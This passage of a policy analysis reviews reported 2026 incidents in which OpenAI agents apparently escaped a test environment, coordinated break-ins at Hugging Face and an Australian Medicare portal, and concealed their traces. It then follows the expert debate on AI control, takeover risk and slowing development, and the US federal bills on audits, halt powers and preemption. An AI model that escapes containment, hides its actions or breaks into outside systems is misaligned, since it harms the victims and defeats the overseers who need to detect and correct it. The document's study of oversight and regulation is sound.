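None of these first accounts appears to have resulted from a transparency mandate. SB 53 would probably have added little. None of the incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the law's clause on deception could have applied. OpenAI's agents concealed some of their activity, but lawyers could argue over whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, as the clause requires, and whether a hacking test falls under the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception.

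Even if the clause applied, OpenAI would have had to report only to California, not to Hugging Face, Australia or the public. If the 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach and started on 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

Neely takes the voluntary reports as a sign that private scrutiny can work before regulation arrives, as it did when insurers inspected ships and electrical goods. Trajectory Labs had a reason to be candid because it knew that Epoch AI would publish its own account. This incentive works only if the victim knows what has happened, as Hugging Face did and the operators of the Medicare portal did not.

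In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight, and disclosed six more incidents. The framework covers near misses that SB 53 leaves out, but OpenAI can change it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. The published cases are a small sample that the companies largely selected, so they cannot show how often such behaviour occurs or whether it is becoming more common.

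### What Kapoor and Narayanan changed

Kapoor and Narayanan's 14 September response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, describes two reactions to the break-in. AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment failure that would get worse as agents learned to reason covertly, while security specialists mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

The two optimists mostly side with the security specialists. They argue that known control methods (safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what it can access) would have prevented the break-in. But they think controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem that needs much more investment. They expect developers to achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

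They also admit three mistakes. They paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release, while a company is developing and testing it. They were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. And they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields, such as hacking, while remaining poor at others.

The first admission matters most for disclosure. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan mainly wanted information about AI in use, while pessimists wanted to know what was happening inside the companies. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both began in internal tests, so optimists now have their own reason to want reports on unreleased models.

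Kapoor and Narayanan also claim some support for their original view, which predicted that signs of danger would appear gradually. In these cases, the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an open question whether public anger will change how companies behave, and they call this a test of their framework. Parekh writes that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. That is some evidence for the framework, though a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

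A pessimist can answer that the published cases include only agents that were caught. If others had hidden their traces well, they would be missing from those cases, and the record would look just as reassuring. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for nearly two months even though OpenAI held the records of its agent's actions.

### Resilience or restrictions

The incidents did not persuade Kapoor and Narayanan to support limits on what companies may release. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies organise safety work. They also want urgent investment in defences against hacking.

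Kapoor and Narayanan had set out the reasons earlier, in their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of AI and jobs but thought the risks justified extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

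They give the example of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it to hide from the police, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows the harm a mistaken restriction can do, but not how often fears about a new technology prove mistaken.

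Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience, their preferred remedy, requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and power companies to work together, which the US federal government is bad at organising. An order to a handful of AI companies is simpler, which makes it tempting even if it works less well.

Incidents caused by criminals support the case for resilience better than those caused by careless developers. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) mentions a hacker who used AI agents in October to breach more than 100 company websites. Better-defended websites might stop such a person, but better controls inside a developer's own test environment would not. The Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, began where the developer could have prevented it.

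Other sceptics of catastrophe conceded less about the agents. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. It still accepts that the risks are real, because software can do terrible damage without a will of its own. Its writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, expect most new risks to resemble old ones and to need familiar remedies.

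### What pessimists saw in the same events

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote the outside investigation with two others, discussed its findings in a podcast interview that Patel (2026) published under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training AI models on human feedback, made the most detailed pessimistic case. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He argues that the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to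 overcome or try to seize full control.

An optimist would object to those same two steps, because an agent that cheats on a test has a narrow aim, and the incident doesn't show how it would come to want control of a government. Christiano replies that he expects AI to start automating AI research within a year or two, and that he thinks a swarm of AI systems could attempt to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop when it matters more.

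Irving (2026), writing in *Time*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. His title, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, directly contradicts the continuity that Kapoor and Narayanan expect.

The two camps disagreed about control before the incidents. In its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejected six claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment. Its members accepted in the 2025 joint statement that control helps with weaker systems, but they expected it to fail as AI became superhuman. The agents of 2026 were not superhuman, so both sides could say the break-in fitted their view.

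### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 appeared in July, the month of the break-in. It would require far more disclosure than any earlier law or joint proposal. The United States and China would agree to slow AI development, and each would need to verify the other's compliance without relying on trust. The plan would also require security strong enough to stop governments from stealing trained parameters, and continued public access to leading models. It compares four arrangements and gives rough guesses of how much new knowledge about AI methods would leak to secret projects.

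| Arrangement | What people outside could see | New models allowed? | Estimated share of new methods leaked |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and training runs | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, some with redactions | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, since researchers and auditors stay on site | Yes | 14% |
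| Shutdown | Declarations of computing power and the results of inspections | No | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project recommends that companies build new models only in monitored research data centres, while other centres run approved models for customers. Trained parameters and some training data would stay secret, but anyone could request other records from the research centres. Anyone could also buy computing time there and run their own experiments.

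Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would make it hard to smuggle out a model's parameters. At that rate, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to send, even if nobody else used the connection.

The main reason for so much openness is to improve decisions. A government judging a company's safety case today must rely largely on that company's employees, because few others know the latest results. If everyone could see the research, academics and rival companies could point out mistakes.

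The second reason is to prevent abuse of power. A company or government could secretly train a model to favour its own interests, and a complete public record would expose this.

Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. If a model whose reasoning humans cannot read offered an advantage, a company might develop one for fear that a rival would do so first. But if every rival could copy the method at once, the company would gain little by accepting the extra danger.

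METR's work in 2026 illustrates the problem the plan is meant to solve. Its staff assessed the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They had to explain in advance how each question related to that risk, so they could not just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss what it had learned.

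The plan describes serious drawbacks. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not keep the results private. Leading developers would lose their advantage over competitors, and parts of the US government would resist sharing so much with China. Published methods would also help secret projects, a drawback the plan accepts because it treats bad regulation as the greater danger.

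If the danger is small, total research transparency would make developers give up their most valuable secrets for little benefit, so it is not a no-regrets policy. It makes sense mainly to someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely and expects the two governments to act on what they learn. An optimist can consistently support publishing safety plans and reject this proposal, even though both are called transparency.

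### Calls to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

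OpenAI had already moved in this direction. It lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, but on 9 September 2026 Curi, Mills and Fried published *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Each company would still fall behind its rivals if it slowed down alone. Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* compares this problem to the nuclear arms race and gives it as a reason for rules that bind every developer equally. Disclosure can show whether a rival has slowed down, but it doesn't reduce the disadvantage of slowing down alone.

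War on the Rocks warns that the companies' calls could become "performative restraint", because the companies keep much of the power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. Senator Josh Hawley complained that AI executives wanted an exemption from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, as a reward for problems their own products had caused. He preferred to make them liable. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees with Hawley about liability but objects when people on the libertarian right use it to argue against regulation.

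Liability therefore gained support from people who otherwise disagree. Dean Ball's objection to SB 1047 was about harm that customers cause with a model. At Hugging Face, the developer itself was running the agents, so a liability rule limited to such cases would avoid much of his objection.

Ball is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures. In September he wrote that human experts already could not, or soon would not be able to, give strong assurances that the most advanced systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he called for an end to the AI "race" and for international coordination on alignment, security and monitoring. In an October lecture at Harvard, he urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans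 as the driving force in society.

This is a marked change of emphasis for Ball, who in 2024 called parts of a California bill science fiction. It is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the evidence, because he has changed employers and his new one was under heavy criticism when he wrote. He has not said that he now favours the kind of liability or safety standard he opposed in 2024.

### Whether beliefs moved

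Surveys cannot yet show whether the incidents changed many minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a survey of experts conducted in April and May, before the break-in. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These are forecasts of when AI will outperform skilled professionals, and people who agree on the date can still disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

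The METR question in the institute's 2023 study was much closer to what happened. The investigation of the break-in found that agents had escaped a test environment and coordinated an attack. That is some evidence for answering yes, but it does not establish all the abilities the question listed. A new survey of the same participants would show how much this partial result had changed their views.

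The public statements suggest that both sides became more worried. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they underestimated some dangers and now call for urgent action on hacking. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. An earlier collection of estimates listed his estimate for an existential catastrophe at about 50 percent, so the incidents seem to have affected what he wants done now more than his estimate of the danger. Both sides can become more worried without their views getting closer, as in the invented example of a warning that raises both forecasts.

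Leading figures in both camps now accept that AI agents can coordinate and break into outside systems without being told to, and that developers had not contained them adequately. Much of the argument has therefore shifted to remedies. Kapoor and Narayanan want control, liability and resilience, while Christiano and the AI Futures Project want to slow development.

But the choice of remedy still depends largely on the disputed question of whether control methods can keep pace with more capable agents. If they can, slowing down would sacrifice a lot for little benefit, but if they can't, investing in control may only delay the danger. Developers could provide evidence by testing how often their safeguards stop agents that try to evade them, repeating the test on each new model, and publishing the results. A falling success rate would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's cautious optimism,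 while a steady one would count against the AI Futures Project's expectation that control will fail, at least until the models become superhuman.

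## June to December 2026: proposals add audits and powers to stop a model

The main federal proposals of 2026 kept the disclosures that both camps had endorsed. Several added outside audits, and some would let the government suspend a model. Several would also override state laws, and this was as contentious as the safety rules.

### The June draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing a bill, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Obernolte's office, 2026).

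Much of the frontier AI section in the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) resembled California's SB 53. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident, as under SB 53, but the draft counted any loss of control of a model as one, even if nobody was hurt.

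The draft also brought back a stronger version of the audits that California had dropped. Twice a year, a federally licensed private organisation would have checked whether each large developer was following the rules and whether its safety measures were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have issued the licences. The draft had no section on stopping a model.

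Parts of the draft were designed for learning. CAISI would have told Congress every year which legal powers it lacked. The disclosure rules would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, and because companies had a year to publish their frameworks, the duty would have run for only about two years. But another clause would have barred any government from regulating an activity using information that a company had given CAISI about it. It is unclear whether this clause covered audit reports, which CAISI could refer to the Attorney General. Such a ban may make companies more candid, but it also makes it harder to use their disclosures when writing later rules.

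A separate House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, followed on 25 June. It is easily confused with the later FRONTIER Act. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders within 48 hours.

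### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides companies into three tiers and measures their revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
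- A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Every year an outside auditor checks whether it does so, and the company publishes the audit report with redactions.
- A company that has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether its safety measures are adequate.

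These reporting rules would have covered the incidents of 2026 better than California's do. The bill requires companies to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody is injured. It does not define loss of control, but if the term covered OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal, the company would have had to report the breach by about 15 August, 26 days before it wrote to the Australian agency. But the bill, like SB 53, would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

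The adequacy assessment goes much further than disclosure because it requires judging the danger itself. Under the bill, safety measures are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that nobody has a sound way to estimate such probabilities.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent expects a loss of $1 billion and approves the developer's measures, while one who puts it at 5 percent expects a loss of $50 billion and does not. The developer chooses which licensed verifier to hire, so it has a reason to choose an optimistic one. The bill limits this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved fall short.

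A company that receives a bad assessment has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do, and the verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not require the company to follow the verifier's advice, but regulations under it could.

The bill also requires officials to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and allows them to tighten those requirements. They must review the thresholds for coverage at least every two years, but may only raise them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, officials would need a new act of Congress to extend the law to those models.

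### When the government could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's.

An emergency order would first be provisional, for up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings. The company could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, D.C. Anyone who broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

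The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Since a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material, a Secretary could find that one was present well before any harm was close. The bill doesn't specify which test result would be enough for such a finding. The Secretary must apply any methods the department has published before making a final finding, but does not have to publish any. Depending on how cautious they are, a Secretary could therefore act on weak signs or never act at all. An "if-then" rule of the kind Winter and Bullock suggested would specify in advance which results require action.

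In June, the federal government had already used other means to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. An optimist who fears arbitrary government action could support the power because of this limit.

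OpenAI released a proposal on 2 June, and Anthropic published its own plan, the Advanced AI Framework, eight days later. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic proposed tests like those for aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI also proposed compulsory testing before release, but the testers could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline.

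In October Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill based on its framework. The power to stop a model seems narrower in the draft, because only a federal judge could order a halt, at the Commerce Department's request. The risk would also have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

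Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the companies had disclosed caused damage or deaths on the scale set by the draft's trigger. The power to stop a model might still have been useful, because the trigger requires only a risk of such harm. But a judge would have needed evidence that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in could soon do something far worse.

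| Proposal | Disclosure | Audit | Power to halt a model and its trigger | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 15 days | Licensed organisation checks compliance and adequacy twice a year | No such section | Bars laws on developing AI models for three years |
| Anthropic's framework (June) | Test findings | Independent evaluation | Government, if a model fails its tests | Leaves states full authority unless a strong federal law passes |
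| FRONTIER Act (July) | Safety framework, model reports, incidents within 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy assessment of the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Bars state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Senators' bill (September) | Required of certain AI companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
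| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Safety plans, model reports, incidents | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Federal judge, if there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Overrides some state laws |

Two Democrats, Chris Coons and Brian Schatz, and two Republicans, Katie Britt and James Lankford, proposed the senators' bill. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on 24 September that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. Because the president can now dismiss the commission's members at will, enforcement could depend heavily on the president's attitude to AI.

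### State laws and the White House accord

While Congress debated, states passed laws, which Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, summarises. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. Connecticut passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires the kind of audit that California dropped, and starts it two years earlier than California would have. This is some evidence for the optimists' fear that disclosure laws lead to stricter ones, though a compliance audit checks only whether a company follows its own safety plan.

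The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee among the accord's terms. Even this mild agreement includes an audit, which Ball and Kokotajlo had left out of their joint proposal two years earlier.

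The main difference between the accord and the Illinois law is that Illinois can enforce its audit requirement, whereas nobody can take a company to court for ignoring the accord.

### The bargain over preemption

A federal disclosure rule can set a minimum, or floor, which covers companies in every state and lets states demand more, or a maximum, or ceiling, which replaces state rules and prevents stricter ones. The difference is in how far the rule preempts, or displaces, state law. Both versions can impose identically worded duties on developers.

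Pessimists may support a federal floor because it adds to what the states require, while optimists may support a federal ceiling because it stops state regulation from growing. Preemption can also be part of a trade in which pessimists give up future state laws in return for federal audits and a power to stop models, and optimists accept both to get a single set of rules.

The terms of the trade changed over the summer. The June draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would bar only state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, but this narrower ban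 has no end date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ban's targets.

If Congress later did nothing, the federal disclosure rules in the June draft would have expired and the states would have regained their authority. Under July's FRONTIER Act, the federal rules would stay and the states would remain excluded. A pessimist who expects Congress to be slow should therefore care more about getting a strong text in the July version, because a weak one would be hard to correct.

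The FRONTIER Act's list of barred state rules does not mention safety standards. Read literally, the list would stop a state from requiring a report on a model's catastrophic risks but might still let it forbid the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, a question courts would have to decide. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the disclosure and audit rules.

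Another difficulty is that Congress could override state laws before the federal system works, leaving neither in force for a while. Khan warns of this gap in OpenAI's plan, which would also preempt the states, but the FRONTIER Act has the same problem. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a framework under federal law. During that year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement.

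### Who supports and opposes the bills

*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the June draft. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call wrote that preemption had already brought Trahan significant criticism.

The FRONTIER Act won more praise. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He liked that it licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, so that their methods can change as AI does. Fathom, which favours independent verification, welcomed the bill for the same provision and called the bill a starting point.

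Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard, also saw progress. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft had a section protecting whistleblowers, the measure on which the camps had agreed most clearly. The FRONTIER Act leaves out that protection and adds rules that the camps had disputed.

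The bill's sponsors disagree about where it should lead. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam calling the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill "only the first step". The Republican Scott Franklin supports the bill because it covers only a handful of companies and spares smaller ones unnecessary red tape. Scott Peters, another Democrat, wants clear national standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

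Developers' positions on preemption are also conditional. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless a strong federal law passed. Its October draft would override some state laws, so the company presumably thinks the draft is strong enough. A pessimist who agrees with the principle could still reject the draft as too weak.

### After the midterm elections

In November the Democrats won majorities in Congress, while a Republican remains in the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll doesn't show that most voters want stricter safety rules, because the question combined AI with data centres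 and many people may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties but had not become law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. They will have several rivals, most of which go well beyond disclosure:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems, which agents had shown by the time it appeared in September, though it lists other criteria too.
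- Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their systems, as SB 1047 would have done. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the developers and operators. Trahan has a similar bill in the House.

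Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. His federal programme combines transparency with externally verified safety standards, fines for breaking them and whistleblower protection. It is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would also override his state law, so he may be hard to persuade on preemption.

Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest to create openings for legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and the president can veto what passes. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI development as coming from "negative forces". He seems more likely to sign a bill that mainly requires disclosure and limits state regulation than one that imposes a pause, but many Democrats would then have to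 accept preemption.

### Where the new provisions came from

Audits returned to proposals in 2026 before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain their return. OpenAI's proposal of 2 June already included SB 315 in its list of state laws, and the Great American AI Act included licensed auditors two days later. SB 1047 and the 2025 joint statement had included audits even earlier. This sequence differs from the one predicted by the theory of regulating to learn, in which disclosure produces evidence and the evidence leads to stricter rules.

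The origin of the power to stop a model is harder to trace. The power appears in the FRONTIER Act but not in the June draft, and the incident became public between the two. But the printed bill is dated 22 July, two days after OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, and its section on emergency orders is about 16 pages long, so it is unlikely that anyone wrote all of it in response. By then, Anthropic's proposal for blocking dangerous models was six weeks old, and the government had halted Anthropic's own models in June.

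The incident gave the sponsors an argument. The Republican Erin Houchin said the breakout was "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". After the summer, other lawmakers proposed bills on liability, agents and kill switches, and the elections gave some of them a majority. These responses followed evidence that had not come from disclosure laws. OpenAI's June proposal also mentioned early signs of recursive self-improvement, which no law had required the company to publish.

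California's disclosure law, SB 53, gave federal lawmakers tested wording and gave companies practice in complying, though it had not yet produced much evidence about AI's dangers. The FRONTIER Act takes its computing threshold, safety frameworks and most of its definition of catastrophic risk from SB 53, and OpenAI asked Congress to build on what the states had done.
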